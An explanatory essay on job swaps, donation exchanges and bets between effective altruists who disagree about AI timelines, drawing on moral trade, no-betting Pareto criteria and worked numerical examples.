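In 2018 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum proposed that the whole movement make exchanges like this, and called it *talent trading*. In the post's example, Allison thinks animal suffering is the most important problem but has a PhD in machine learning and a background in policy. Bettina thinks AI is far more important but has trained in economics and worked as a farm animal activist. Each could probably find a job in her preferred field. But if each took a job in the other's preferred field, both fields would get a better worker, however important each field really is.

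One worry is that people may work badly on a cause they consider second best. According to the proposal, motivation can't be entirely fixed, because many people in the movement have already changed causes at least once. Researchers' motivation may be less flexible than software engineers', though, because researchers spend much of their time judging which problems matter. *Epistemic trade* (2021), an essay about people who agree to act on each other's beliefs, adds that people may also be less competent when they act on beliefs they don't share. For example, someone who has never believed that a virus spreads through the air may not notice when a mask matters most.

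If working in the field they favoured less made Ana and Ben both 25% less productive, the swap would still produce more of each kind of work than before, with 1.05 units of AI safety work and 1.5 of other-risk work. If the loss were above about 29%, the output of AI safety work would fall below its original level. Above about 37%, Ana would rather not swap. People who want to prevent global catastrophes should find such a swap easier than Allison and Bettina would, because someone who ranks AI first usually thinks pandemics are a serious danger too.

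Another objection is that people don't make these swaps in practice. The 2018 proposal treated this as a more serious objection than the worry about motivation, because nobody wants to leave their favourite cause if they expect everyone else to stay in theirs. It suggested that people who already work outside their top cause should say so publicly, to make the practice seem normal. It also noted that two people can rarely trade places directly. A donor could instead compensate for a move by giving money to the cause the person is leaving.

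80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends taking an option that is slightly worse in your own view if it is much better in other people's, and expecting similar favours from the community over time. This is a looser arrangement than a matched swap. On this advice Ben should move first. If he goes into AI safety, he does 0.16 less good by his own credence and 7.44 more by Ana's. If Ana moves, she does 1.2 less good by her own credence and 6.8 more by Ben's. But the advice only works if the community returns such favours. If Ana knows that Ben and everyone like him will stay where they are, she does the most good, in her own view, in AI safety.

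Comparative advantage can also change as other people arrive. Suppose one person is 50% better than a colleague at operations and 75% better at research. She goes into operations because that is where the shortage is, and the colleague does research. A few years later someone joins who is better at operations than either of them, and by then she may find it hard to return to research. Her choice wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the movement had better operations in the meantime. 80,000 Hours expects a growing community to become more like the general population, so it suggests leaning towards skills that are rare in that population, such as knowledge of biological risks.

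People's skills also tend to match their beliefs, which limits how many can gain from a swap. Someone who studies machine learning is probably more likely to hear the arguments for short timelines, and someone who cares about pandemics is more likely to have studied biology. Most people may therefore resemble Ana and Ben in the first version of the example, where each already preferred the job that suited their skills.

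People who could gain from a swap still have to find each other. 80,000 Hours gives an example from its early days, when Benjamin Todd and a colleague called Matt were both deciding whether to run the organisation or earn money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and Matt could earn more, which was one reason for their choice. But they knew each other and were comparing the same two jobs. Usually, if one person turns down a job, a stranger takes it, and what the stranger would otherwise have done matters too.

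West therefore thinks the theory misleads people more often than it helps them. Applicants rarely know who else is applying, so he wants them to apply and let the employer compare the candidates. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer how much the other candidates would achieve, and what they would do if they didn't get the job. It also suggests asking what yearly donation the organisation would value as much as having the applicant on staff.

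### Calls to move from AI to biosecurity

A person can also change fields without anyone moving the other way. Greg Lewis, a doctor, became a researcher on biological risks partly because few other researchers in effective altruism had medical training. 80,000 Hours uses his case to argue that someone with a medical background may be right to work on pandemics even if they think AI is the more pressing problem.

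Ajeya Cotra (2025) made a broader appeal that October in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, saying that a number of generalists (people good at operations, analysis, writing and getting things done) should probably leave AI safety and policy for biosecurity. She puts the existential risk from AI at about 20–30% and the risk from biology at about 1–3%, but she argues that far fewer people work on biosecurity and that much of the work is straightforward, such as detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and developing ways to sterilise air and surfaces. She especially wants people with engineering or hard-science backgrounds who like solving technical problems but wouldn't make good machine learning researchers.

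Cotra says that biosecurity isn't her field and that she largely relies on Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the risk. He runs the biosecurity programme at the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In August 2025 he told Wiblin that fewer than 100 people were working full-time on strategies that cover the worst biological catastrophes. He also said that biological risk was at most ten times less important than AI risk. That slightly understates the gap between his own numbers, since the 30% he used for AI is ten to thirty times his 1–3% for biological risk.

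Others have since made similar appeals. *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk*, by a member of Snyder-Beattie's team, counts about 160 people working full-time on reducing existential risk from biology, compared with more than 200 *organisations* in AI safety. Only about ten people work full-time on policy for mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that most immune systems might fail to recognise. The projects on the list include stockpiling masks for essential workers and testing ways to turn a bedroom into a cleanroom with household materials. According to the list, the projects mainly lack committed people with good judgement to run them, and a biology degree is rarely necessary.

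*If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, by someone who supports local effective altruism groups, also says the main constraint is a lack of people, and calls for people with experience in logistics, government and starting organisations. It cites an estimate that known measures could remove almost 95% of the risk. According to 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie's team thinks its plan could remove at least half of it.

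Whether biosecurity's smaller workforce makes up for its smaller risk depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose that doubling the number of people working on either risk would remove the same share of it. The value of one more person is then proportional to the size of the risk divided by the number of people already working on it. By Cotra's figures, AI risk is about seven to thirty times larger. With 160 people in biosecurity, a newcomer would do more good there if AI safety already had more than about 1,100 people at the low end of that range, or 4,800 at the high end. Spread over 200 organisations, that is an average of 5 or 24 people each. The shortage of people in biosecurity could be enough to justify the move at the lower figure, but at the higher one the case probably also depends on Cotra being right that biosecurity work is easier to do well.

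The estimate of biological risk matters even more. The median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01%. If that were the true figure and AI risk were still 20%, 320,000 people would have to be working on AI safety before the next person should choose biosecurity. So anyone who doubts that a pandemic could kill nearly everyone has good reason to reject the appeal, unless they are equally sceptical about AI. When a reader told Cotra that there was little evidence of existential risk from biology, she cited mirror life as an example of a danger that could be existential if the world were unprepared.

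Another reader objected that the percentages leave out other reasons to work on AI, such as improving the long-run future if humanity survives. Cotra agreed that this is a much stronger reason for people who care about such work and are good at it. But she replied that most generalists in the field work on AI takeover or misuse, which she thinks can fairly be compared with biological risk. The 1–3% figure probably leaves out the risk of a misaligned AI using a bioweapon to take over, so the comparison may understate the value of biosecurity.

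### Scarce staff and short timelines

None of these appeals depends on long timelines. Cotra says that Snyder-Beattie's timelines are quite short and similar to hers, and that his 1–3% figure already takes them into account. She is therefore asking people who may well agree with Ruth about AI to do the work that the simple proposal gives to Omar. They don't need a trade to justify this. If Cotra is right about the shortage, a generalist with short timelines does more good in biosecurity by their own standards, even if nobody replaces them in AI safety.

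The scarcity argument weakens as people act on it. If another 160 people joined the field, the number of AI safety workers needed to justify the next move would double, to between about 2,100 and 9,600. Cotra limits her advice to the current margin, and a similar appeal on the forum was only for the next three to five undecided entrepreneurial people. A change in timelines would not directly affect this part of the argument, though it might change how many people wanted to work in each field.

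Timelines have more influence on which biosecurity projects are worth doing. Snyder-Beattie wanted to carry out his plan in about two and a half years, or by early 2028, counting from August 2025. When Wiblin asked whether AI was the reason for that deadline, Snyder-Beattie said "possibly", and that he also thought it was achievable. He thought even a 10% chance that AI would help people make biological weapons faster was a reason to sprint. Most of the ten projects have target dates in 2027. Their author expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the near term.

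Such a schedule makes sense if AI will soon make an attack easier but won't transform the world before 2028. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of AI surpassing top experts before then should instead favour the projects that would protect people soonest.

The value of the masks in Snyder-Beattie's plan depends on the timeline. He hopes to get the price of a reusable respirator that keeps for 20 years down to $10, or 50 cents per person per year of protection. If AI ended the danger after five years, the cost would be $2 per useful year, which is four times as much but still cheap enough that Ruth and Omar could both want the masks bought.

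## Moral trade, and trade between people who disagree only about facts

Ruth and Omar can both want the masks bought because they have the same values and disagree only about when AI will arrive. The best-known account of trade between people who disagree, *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015), is instead about people whose moral views differ. Ord uses the term "moral trade" for any trade that these differences make possible. Much of his account also applies to disagreements about timelines, but an agreement based on differing forecasts has an extra problem, because forecasts can be wrong.

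### The vegetarian, the donor and the gun campaigners

In Ord's first example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants less animal suffering, and her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to help people in poor countries. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he enjoys many vegetarian dishes and eats meat mainly for convenience. Victoria cares somewhat about poverty and gives about $100 a year. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul makes a small sacrifice, and in return several hundred dollars a year of Victoria's money goes to the poor. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

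People can also trade when they are on opposite sides of the same issue. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity fighting a gun control bill, and her co-worker Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a charity supporting it. The gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send all $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both like.

This deal can still work if the two also disagree about facts. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Rebecca then values the two gifts together the same as $500 to her side alone. She should accept the deal if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her side. If each thought their own side *k* times as effective, the threshold would be (1 − 1/*k*)/2, which is zero when *k* is 1 and stays below a half however large *k* is. The disagreement makes the trade less attractive to both of them,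 so it can't be their reason for trading.

Some trades of this kind have taken place. Around the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites such as Nader Trader and VotePair helped voters in different states swap votes. A Ralph Nader supporter in a swing state would vote for Al Gore, and a Gore supporter in a safe state would vote for Nader. Gore gained a vote where it might affect the result, and Nader still got a vote towards the 5% he needed for federal funding. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to take equal donations meant for the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades, presumably for legal reasons.

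For *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc surveyed about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 election. Large majorities were open to cancelling out opposed donations, though fewer were open to it for reproductive rights than for party politics.

### What an agreement has to beat

Ord scores each option by each party's moral view and plots the two scores as a point on a graph. An option is *Pareto optimal* if no other option is better by one view and at least as good by the other. One of the points is the default, and the parties will only agree on options above and to the right of it. Some Pareto optimal options lie elsewhere, and one of the parties will refuse them.

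The same method works when the two scores come from two credences. The table below shows what Ruth and Omar could do with a year's work each, again with made-up values. The first three rows are sums of entries from the original table of values. The last two are joint projects that need both a biologist and a programmer.

| Option | AI comes soon | AI comes later | By Ruth's credence (60%) | By Omar's credence (10%) |
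|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default: Ruth in AI safety, Omar in other-risk work | 12 | 8 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Both in AI safety | 20 | 4 | 13.6 | 5.6 |
| Both in other-risk work | 4 | 12 | 7.2 | 11.2 |
| Screening DNA orders together | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Building safeguards against AI-designed pathogens together | 16 | 8 | 12.8 | 8.8 |

Without the joint projects, Ruth and Omar would have nothing to agree on, because they would divide the work by timeline anyway, and putting both of them in the same field would make one of them worse off. Both prefer either joint project to this default, but Ruth prefers the safeguards and Omar prefers the DNA screening. Ord leaves such choices to bargaining.

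He also considers two people who would achieve more by teaming up, but who each think joining the other's project is slightly worse than working alone. They could take turns, toss a coin, or have the person whose project they choose move some donations to the other's favourite charity. A coin toss between the two fields wouldn't help Ruth and Omar, because the table includes no bonus for working in the same field. An even chance of each field is worth 10.4 to Ruth and 8.4 to Omar, the same as the default.

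### Differences in values, in beliefs, or in both

An agreement between Ruth and Omar is not moral trade by Ord's definition, because they have the same moral views. He also excludes a case in which two charities swap a car for a website redesign, even if their directors disagree about morality, because the charities' different needs make the swap possible. But Ord notes in a footnote that differing beliefs can also give people a reason to trade, and that much stock-market trade happens only because people disagree about what a share will be worth.

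The job swap between Ana and Ben was a *belief-based trade*, a trade made possible because the parties expect different things to happen.

Suppose Lena and Tom both think there is a 35% chance that AI comes soon, but have different values. Lena cares only about whether humanity survives, while Tom cares about every death, so an epidemic that kills ten million people matters far more to him. Lena therefore leans towards working on AI safety and Tom towards working on pandemics. If Lena is a biologist and Tom is a programmer, a job swap in which she works on pandemics and he works on AI safety could be a moral trade.

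When people differ in both values and beliefs, a bad deal can look good to all of them. Suppose Priya wants to help farm animals, Jonas wants to help the global poor, and each has $10,000 to give. Priya, like Ruth, thinks there is a 60% chance that AI comes soon, while Jonas, like Omar, thinks the chance is 10%. They put the money in a fund that will pay everything to Priya's cause if AI comes soon and everything to Jonas's if it doesn't. Priya expects $12,000 for animals and Jonas expects $18,000 for the poor, a total of $30,000 from a fund that contains $20,000.

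Pelc points out that each party to a moral trade would rather the other shared their view, whereas someone who likes raspberries gains from living among people who prefer blueberries. Belief-based trade is like moral trade in this respect. Ruth would rather Omar shared her credence, because they would then both work on AI safety, which she considers the best option in the table.

### Tastes can't be mistaken, but beliefs can

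Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two trades that are mathematically the same. In one, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice would give two bananas for an apple, and Bob would give two apples for a banana, so they swap, and Alice ends up with both apples and Bob with both bananas. In the other, Ann and Bill have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance. They agree that Ann gets both dollars if it does and Bill gets both if it doesn't. Each expects to end up with $1.33.

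An onlooker has no reason to try to change Alice's preference for apples, since she can't be wrong about which fruit she likes. But Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, and their bet only moves money from one to the other.

A bet can even destroy wealth. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, retell a story about the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who disagreed about whether a pillow had a natural filling. Stiglitz was 90% sure that it did, and Wilson was 90% sure that it didn't. They bet $100, knowing that they would have to cut the pillow open to settle the bet and that the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to gain $35 (0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100), although together they were certain to lose $50.

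Not every economist accepts this distinction between beliefs and tastes. Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, report three objections from Darrell Duffie. He sees no good philosophical reason to stop consenting people from speculating, he regards beliefs as part of a person's preferences just as tastes are, and he argues that observing behaviour alone isn't enough to tell the two apart. Ruth's choices illustrate the last objection. Someone with Omar's 10% credence would choose exactly as she does if they cared 13.5 times as much about good done in the case where AI comes soon, because (0.1 × 13.5) / 0.9 = 0.6 / 0.4.

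Gilboa and colleagues reply that people treat beliefs and tastes differently. They ask experts for probabilities, argue about them and revise them when they learn more, but they don't ask experts which fruit to like. Ruth and Omar have argued about timelines, so they probably know whether they disagree about the facts or about what matters.

### The no-betting test

Gilboa and colleagues want to rule out bets without ruling out every trade between people who disagree. Let *g* be what happens without the trade and *f* what happens with it, and let *uᵢ* measure how much party *i* values the outcome in each possible state of the world. The trade passes their test if it meets two conditions:

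1. Everyone whom the trade affects expects to do better under *f* than under *g*, by their own credences.
2. There is a single set of probabilities *p₀* for which Σ *p₀*(*s*) *uᵢ*(*f*(*s*)) > Σ *p₀*(*s*) *uᵢ*(*g*(*s*)) for every one of them, where the sums run over the possible states *s*.

*p₀* only has to be a belief that would give all of them a reason to trade if they shared it, so nobody has to believe it.

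The fruit swap passes because it involves no uncertainty. The oil bet fails because Ann gains only if the probability of expensive oil is above one half, and Bill gains only if it is below. Priya and Jonas's fund fails for the same reason. A pure bet is a deal that only moves money between people who faced no risk beforehand and don't enjoy risk for its own sake. Gilboa and colleagues prove that no pure bet can pass.

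Agnes and Barry's deal passes despite a large disagreement. Agnes is 90% confident in her start-up but won't risk her own million dollars on it. Barry, an investor, is only 30% confident, but he provides the million in return for half the profit. He stands to lose $1 million or gain $4.5 million. According to *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013), he therefore benefits at any probability of success above about 18%. Agnes no longer risks any money and benefits at any probability above zero, so both would gain from the deal even if they agreed on the probability, as long as it was above about 18%.

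The shared belief can be one that both parties reject. Suppose Abigail and Bart each invest 2 units in a venture. It returns 3 to Abigail and nothing to Bart in one state, the reverse in a second, and 4 to each in a third. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart of the second. Their deal passes because they would both expect to gain if all three states were equally likely. Gilboa and colleagues defend this by arguing that when two people disagree, at least one of them is wrong and both may be. They admit that a bet would also pass if someone added a far-fetched state in which it brought everyone eternal bliss. People who bet on superintelligence should be especially careful about which states they allow.

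### Stricter tests

Brunnermeier and colleagues consider only weighted averages of the parties' own beliefs. One version of their criterion counts a deal as an improvement if it raises the parties' combined welfare under every such average. The pillow bet does not raise their combined welfare under any of them.

Under Gayer and colleagues' stricter test, each party must think the deal is good for the others too. In their example, Ada will work 16 hours a day for three years on a start-up that she thinks is 90% likely to succeed. Babbage puts the chance at 30%, which is enough for him to invest, but he would tell his own daughter not to do the same as Ada. The deal passes the no-betting test because both would want it if they shared Ada's optimism, but it fails the stricter test because Babbage doesn't think it is good for Ada. The stricter test also avoids a problem with the no-betting test,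 which two successive trades can each pass even though no shared belief would justify their combined effect.

Crès and Tvede argue that no rule against speculation can be fully consistent. They want a regulator to approve any voluntary trade between people with the same beliefs, to approve several voluntary trades together if it approves each one alone, and to keep approving the rest of a package when an unconnected part drops out. They prove that only a regulator that approves every voluntary trade can do all three.

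The proof adds two people, Cai and Djal, who want to insure themselves against swings in the oil price. Ann can insure Cai, who shares her belief, and Bill can insure Djal, who shares his. Each person then has the same money as if Ann had bet with Bill while Cai and Djal insured each other. A regulator who approves the two insurance deals therefore in effect approves the bet. The no-betting test avoids this only by sometimes ruling out a combination of trades that would pass separately.

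### When the parties share their values

These difficulties disappear if the parties have the same values and care only about the good their work does. Let *a* be the amount by which an agreement beats the default if AI comes soon, and *b* the amount if it comes later. Either can be negative. At a credence *p* that AI comes soon, the expected gain is

*G*(*p*) = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

The DNA project does 1 unit less good than the default if AI comes soon and 3 units more if it comes later. If *p* is the probability that AI comes soon, the project's expected gain over the default is 3 − 4*p*, which is linear in *p*. The expected gain is 0.6 units by Ruth's credence and 2.6 by Omar's.

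Any credence *p* between theirs can be written as *p* = 0.6*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*), for some weight *w* between 0 and 1. Because *G* is a straight line, *G*(*p*) = *wG*(0.6) + (1 − *w*)*G*(0.1). If Ruth and Omar both expect a gain, *G*(0.6) and *G*(0.1) are both positive, so *G*(*p*) is too. An agreement they both judge good is therefore good at every credence from 10% to 60%. At their consensus credence of 35%, the DNA project gains 1.6.

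Such an agreement always passes the no-betting test. If Omar adopted Ruth's credence, he would value every option exactly as she does, so her credence can serve as the shared belief. His credence would work equally well, so the agreement also meets Gayer and colleagues' stricter condition and is better on every weighted average of the two beliefs, as Brunnermeier and colleagues require.

The same argument identifies the best agreements. Suppose a planner scores each option by giving weight *w* to Ruth's estimate of its value and 1 − *w* to Omar's. The score equals the option's expected value at the credence 0.6*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*). For the options in the table, the planner's choice depends on that credence as follows.

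| Planner's credence that AI comes soon | Best option |
|---|---|
| 10% to 12.5% | Both in other-risk work |
| 12.5% to 37.5% | DNA screening |
| 37.5% to 50% | Safeguards against AI-designed pathogens |
| 50% to 60% | Both in AI safety |

A planner would never choose the default, and at middling credences would choose the two joint projects, which Ruth and Omar would both accept. If coin tosses between options are allowed, every Pareto optimal agreement is one that some planner of this kind would choose. But Ruth and Omar wouldn't both accept every planner's choice. A planner with a credence of 55% would send them both into AI safety, and Omar would refuse.

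Ruth and Omar have the same values, so the most they can get from an agreement is what they would get by planning together on a single credence somewhere between theirs. They need the agreement because neither will adopt that credence alone. Disagreement between people with the same values therefore does not produce gains in the way that Alice and Bob's different tastes do.

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler derive a similar rule for groups whose tastes also differ. If a group has to respect unanimous choices only when they involve identical beliefs, its values and probabilities should each be a weighted combination of its members'.

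### When credences are only ranges

Few people can give an exact probability for when AI will arrive. Ruth might put her credence between 35% and 75%, and Omar might put his between 5% and 20%. If each accepts only agreements that are good at every credence in their own range, the straight-line argument still works, so any agreement they both accept is good at every credence from 5% to 75%.

The argument fails if they instead judge each option by its worst case. *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* (Gilboa and Samuelson, 2022) extends the no-betting test to people who do this. The test then requires a shared *set* of probabilities, rather than a single shared probability, that would justify the trade for all parties.

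Suppose a colleague could leave AI safety, where a year's work is worth 2 + 8*p*, for a fast project worth 5 no matter when AI arrives. Ruth approves of the move because AI safety is worth only 4.8 at the bottom of her range. Omar also approves, and the move passes the extended test. But at 60%, which is well inside Ruth's range, AI safety is worth 6.8, more than the fast project.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) examines how a group should combine its members' probability ranges when some members decline to judge. In its example, a reform brings a gain of 30 in one state of the world and a loss of 70 in another, so it is worthwhile only if the good state is at least 70% likely. One politician puts the chance at 60–80% and another at 20–30%, so neither will say that the reform is at least as good as doing nothing. If the group adopted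 80%, it would go ahead with a policy that neither had endorsed.

Kurata and Nakamura's solution requires that, for every pair of credences with one from each range, the group keep some weighted average of the two under consideration. This would prevent Ruth and Omar from planning only on the top of Ruth's range.

### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on the parties having the same values. Priya and Jonas would still join their fund if a lawyer charged $1,000 to run it, since Priya would expect $11,400 to go to animals and Jonas would expect $17,100 to go to the poor. But by any single credence, the two causes together lose $1,000 to the fee and gain nothing in return. Ruth and Omar would have no reason to set up such a fund, because they would spend the money on the same things whoever won.

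Some trades between people with different values pass the no-betting test. Rebecca and Christopher's gift to Oxfam passes even when each thinks their own campaigners are better, because both would still want to make it if they thought the two sides were equally effective.

The guarantee can also fail if people with the same values get a private benefit from being proved right. Suppose Ruth and Omar consider spending a month on a public contest over their forecasts, which would mean losing 0.5 units of useful work. The winner would gain reputation that they value as much as 5 units of work, and the loser would lose the same amount. The only certain effect is the lost work, but Ruth expects a net gain of 0.5 (0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 − 0.5) and Omar expects 3.5. Ruth's expected gain is positive only at credences above 55% and Omar's only below 45%, so the contest fails the no-betting test because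 no single credence gives both of them an expected gain.

Ord counts two people who each believe they should put their own family first as having different moral views, because they have different families. Similarly, if Ruth and Omar each want to be the person who prevents the catastrophe, they have different goals.

Even when two people have identical values, a belief "between" theirs has to mean a weighted average of their complete beliefs. If Ruth were sure that AI will come in five years and Omar were sure that it will take forty, the average of their beliefs would be an even chance of each, not certainty that it will take about twenty. An agreement to buy masks that expire after five years and fund training that becomes useful only after thirty could be good in both of their scenarios but bad if AI came in twenty years.

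Averaging credences one at a time causes a similar problem. Suppose a project costs 1 unit and does 10 units of good if AI comes soon and alignment research is tractable. Ruth puts these chances at 90% and 10%, Omar puts them at 10% and 90%, and both treat them as independent. Each sees a 9% chance that both conditions hold and so values the project at 0.9 units, and they agree to drop it. If they averaged each chance separately, they would get 50% for each and value the project at 2.5 units. The correct average is of their credences that both conditions hold, which is 9%, and dropping the project is right by that average.

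Finally, Ruth and Omar may both be wrong. The DNA project does less good than the default at any credence above 75%, and nothing in the argument shows that the best-supported credence lies between theirs.

### People outside the agreement

Ord warns that a moral trade is guaranteed to make things better only according to the moral views of the people who make it. It can make things worse according to other people's views, just as an ordinary trade can harm a bystander. He thinks it very unlikely that these harms would outweigh the benefits if people of all moral views took part, since many trades would also please outsiders.

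For agreements about timelines, we can say more about who those outsiders are. Anyone who shares Ruth and Omar's values and has a credence between theirs will welcome whatever they agree on. Someone with the same values but a credence of 90% will see the DNA project as a loss of 0.6. Someone with different values may object at any credence, for example because they think the money should have gone to farm animals.

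Trade can also reward bad behaviour. Ord imagines someone who starts eating meat hoping that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. A researcher could similarly threaten to leave a field unless paid to stay. Ord doesn't expect this to make trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers in any area where they strongly believed the offers made things worse.

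## Agreements to serve one timeline first and the other later

Ruth thinks the next five years probably matter most, while Omar expects most of the important work to come later. So Omar could help with AI safety now, and Ruth could repay him with pandemic work after the five years if AI hasn't transformed the world by then. People have proposed exchanges like this for careers and donations, and a few have made related bets.

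### Kokotajlo's offers

In late 2020, Kokotajlo asked readers of two online forums how he could usefully bet on his short timelines. He put about a 50% chance on the world reaching, by 2030, a *point of no return* after which people could no longer do much about how AI turned out. He suggested finding capable people who shared his goals but had longer timelines. If they acted on his timelines for the next five years, he would act on theirs from then on.

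Kokotajlo wanted help instead of money because bettors usually settle up once the outcome is known, and by then he expected money to be worth roughly nothing to him, whatever the odds. If AI had taken over, he couldn't spend his winnings on preventing it, and if AI had gone well, the problem he cared about would be over and money might buy little that people didn't already have. One reader proposed staking a share of each side's wealth or influence. Kokotajlo replied that he was trying to make the arrival of AI go well and didn't much care how influential he was afterwards.

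So the long-timelines party has to pay first. Even payment up front didn't solve Kokotajlo's problem, because he had enough money to continue his research and doubted that he could buy the knowledge and colleagues he needed.

He soon returned with three more specific offers to people with longer timelines:

- He would pay them now if they promised to admit publicly that he was right, and give him a platform, should they later come round to his view.
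- He would pay them to have a recorded two-hour conversation about timelines, with a second one whenever he asked for it.
- They would put some percentage of their working hours into projects of his choice for five years, and he would put the same percentage of his into projects of theirs for the rest of his life.

He suspected the exchange of hours was too much to ask of anyone he didn't already work well with. The feedback encouraged him to pursue the other two offers, but he accepted a reader's criticism of the exchange. Another reader said the value of any such deal was hard to calculate and depended on the partner's beliefs. A respondent who would sell an hour for $1,000 capped the price of the conversations at $4,000, but didn't expect to behave differently afterwards. Nobody who answered took up the exchange of hours.

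### How much later work repays a year now

Suppose the original table of values applies again in each five-year period. A year of AI safety work is worth 10 if transformative AI arrives within the period and 2 if it arrives later, while a year of work on other risks is worth 2 in the first case and 6 in the second. Without an agreement, Ruth stays in AI safety and Omar stays in other-risk work. If the first five years pass without transformative AI, Ruth will think it has a 50% chance of arriving in the next five, and Omar will think it has a 10% chance.

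In one possible deal, Omar does a year of AI safety work now, and Ruth does a year and a half of work on other risks in the second period. The table compares this deal with no agreement.

| When AI arrives | Change from Omar's move | Change from Ruth's move | Total | Ruth's probability | Omar's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five years | +8 | 0 | +8 | 60% | 10% |
| Next five years | −4 | −12 | −16 | 20% | 9% |
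| Later | −4 | +6 | +2 | 20% | 81% |

The deal's expected gain is 2 units by Ruth's probabilities and about 1 by Omar's. Since they have the same values, the expected gain is also positive on any weighted average of their beliefs.

Trading one year for one year would not work, because Omar would expect to lose 0.28 units, although Ruth would expect to gain 2.4. Omar needs at least 1.11 years back for each year he gives, partly because AI might arrive before Ruth's turn to give. Ruth would agree to give up to four years for each of his.

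The worst case is the middle row, where AI arrives six or seven years from now. Omar will have worked on AI safety too early, and Ruth will have left it just when it mattered most. Any exchange with a fixed changeover date runs this risk.

### The donation swap

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a similar exchange of donations. Alice thinks AGI will probably arrive within five years and lead to an existential catastrophe. Bob thinks AGI is far away and that global health charities are the best use of money. Bob gives to AI safety until, say, 2030. If there has been no catastrophe by then, Alice gives to global health until her donations equal Bob's total plus interest.

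Suppose Bob gives $10,000 to AI safety now and Alice promises to give $15,000, adjusted for inflation, to global health in five years. If Alice sees a 20% chance that she will have to pay, she expects to give up $3,000 in exchange for Bob's $10,000. Bob could instead invest his $10,000 at 5% above inflation and have about $12,800 for global health after five years. He does better with the swap if he thinks Alice is at least 85% likely to pay.

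### Bets on the end of the world

Some people have made bets with the same order of payment. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that misaligned AI will soon end the world. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth.

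Caplan regards this mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which he could have doubled his money without Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky gets $100 to use even if he is right about the end of the world. Yudkowsky also had Caplan announce that Yudkowsky strongly prefers the world to survive and is trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets.

If both men could borrow and invest at 2% above inflation, $200 in 2030 was worth about $155 in 2017. Caplan gained if repayment was more than 65% likely, and Yudkowsky gained if it was less likely. As a transfer of money alone, the bet fails the no-betting test because no single probability makes it good for both.

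A larger bet followed in 2024. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) explains that 78% of his past donations had gone to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but that he had come to prefer animal welfare and arranged the bet so he could give more to it. He paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they will pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses.

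Grilo put the yearly risk of human extinction at one in ten million, so his main worry was whether Colbourn would pay. He assumed that his money would otherwise have grown by 5% a year above inflation, or about 20% over the period. The bet was therefore worthwhile if he expected to receive at least 60% of the €20,000. He expected 90%, and calculated a gain of €8,000 for animals. Subtracting the growth he gave up would reduce the gain to about €6,000.

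Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to pay, so his expected repayment was €10,000, the same amount PauseAI received. He also thought $10,000 would do much more good at PauseAI in 2024 than $19,000 would at the end of 2027, and he hoped his investments would more than double in the meantime.

Whether this bet passes the no-betting test depends on how much more Colbourn values early money. If he valued a euro equally at either date, he would gain only if the chance of repayment was below 50%. Grilo gains only if it is above 60%, so no single probability would make both gain, and the bet would fail. If both thought repayment was 65% likely, Grilo would gain, and the bet would pass as long as Colbourn thought a euro for PauseAI in 2024 did at least 1.3 times as much good as a euro at the end of 2027. Valuing early money that much more is plausible for someone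 who still sees a 35% chance of extinction within four years.

As of December 2026 both bets are open. Colbourn's payment to Grilo falls due in January 2028, and Yudkowsky's to Caplan two years after that. Colbourn has also made two more deals:

- In March 2025 bruce, in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, reported giving $5,000 to PauseAI's US organisation. Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, if more than a billion biological humans were alive on each date. The condition for the first payment has been met.
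- Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 2030.

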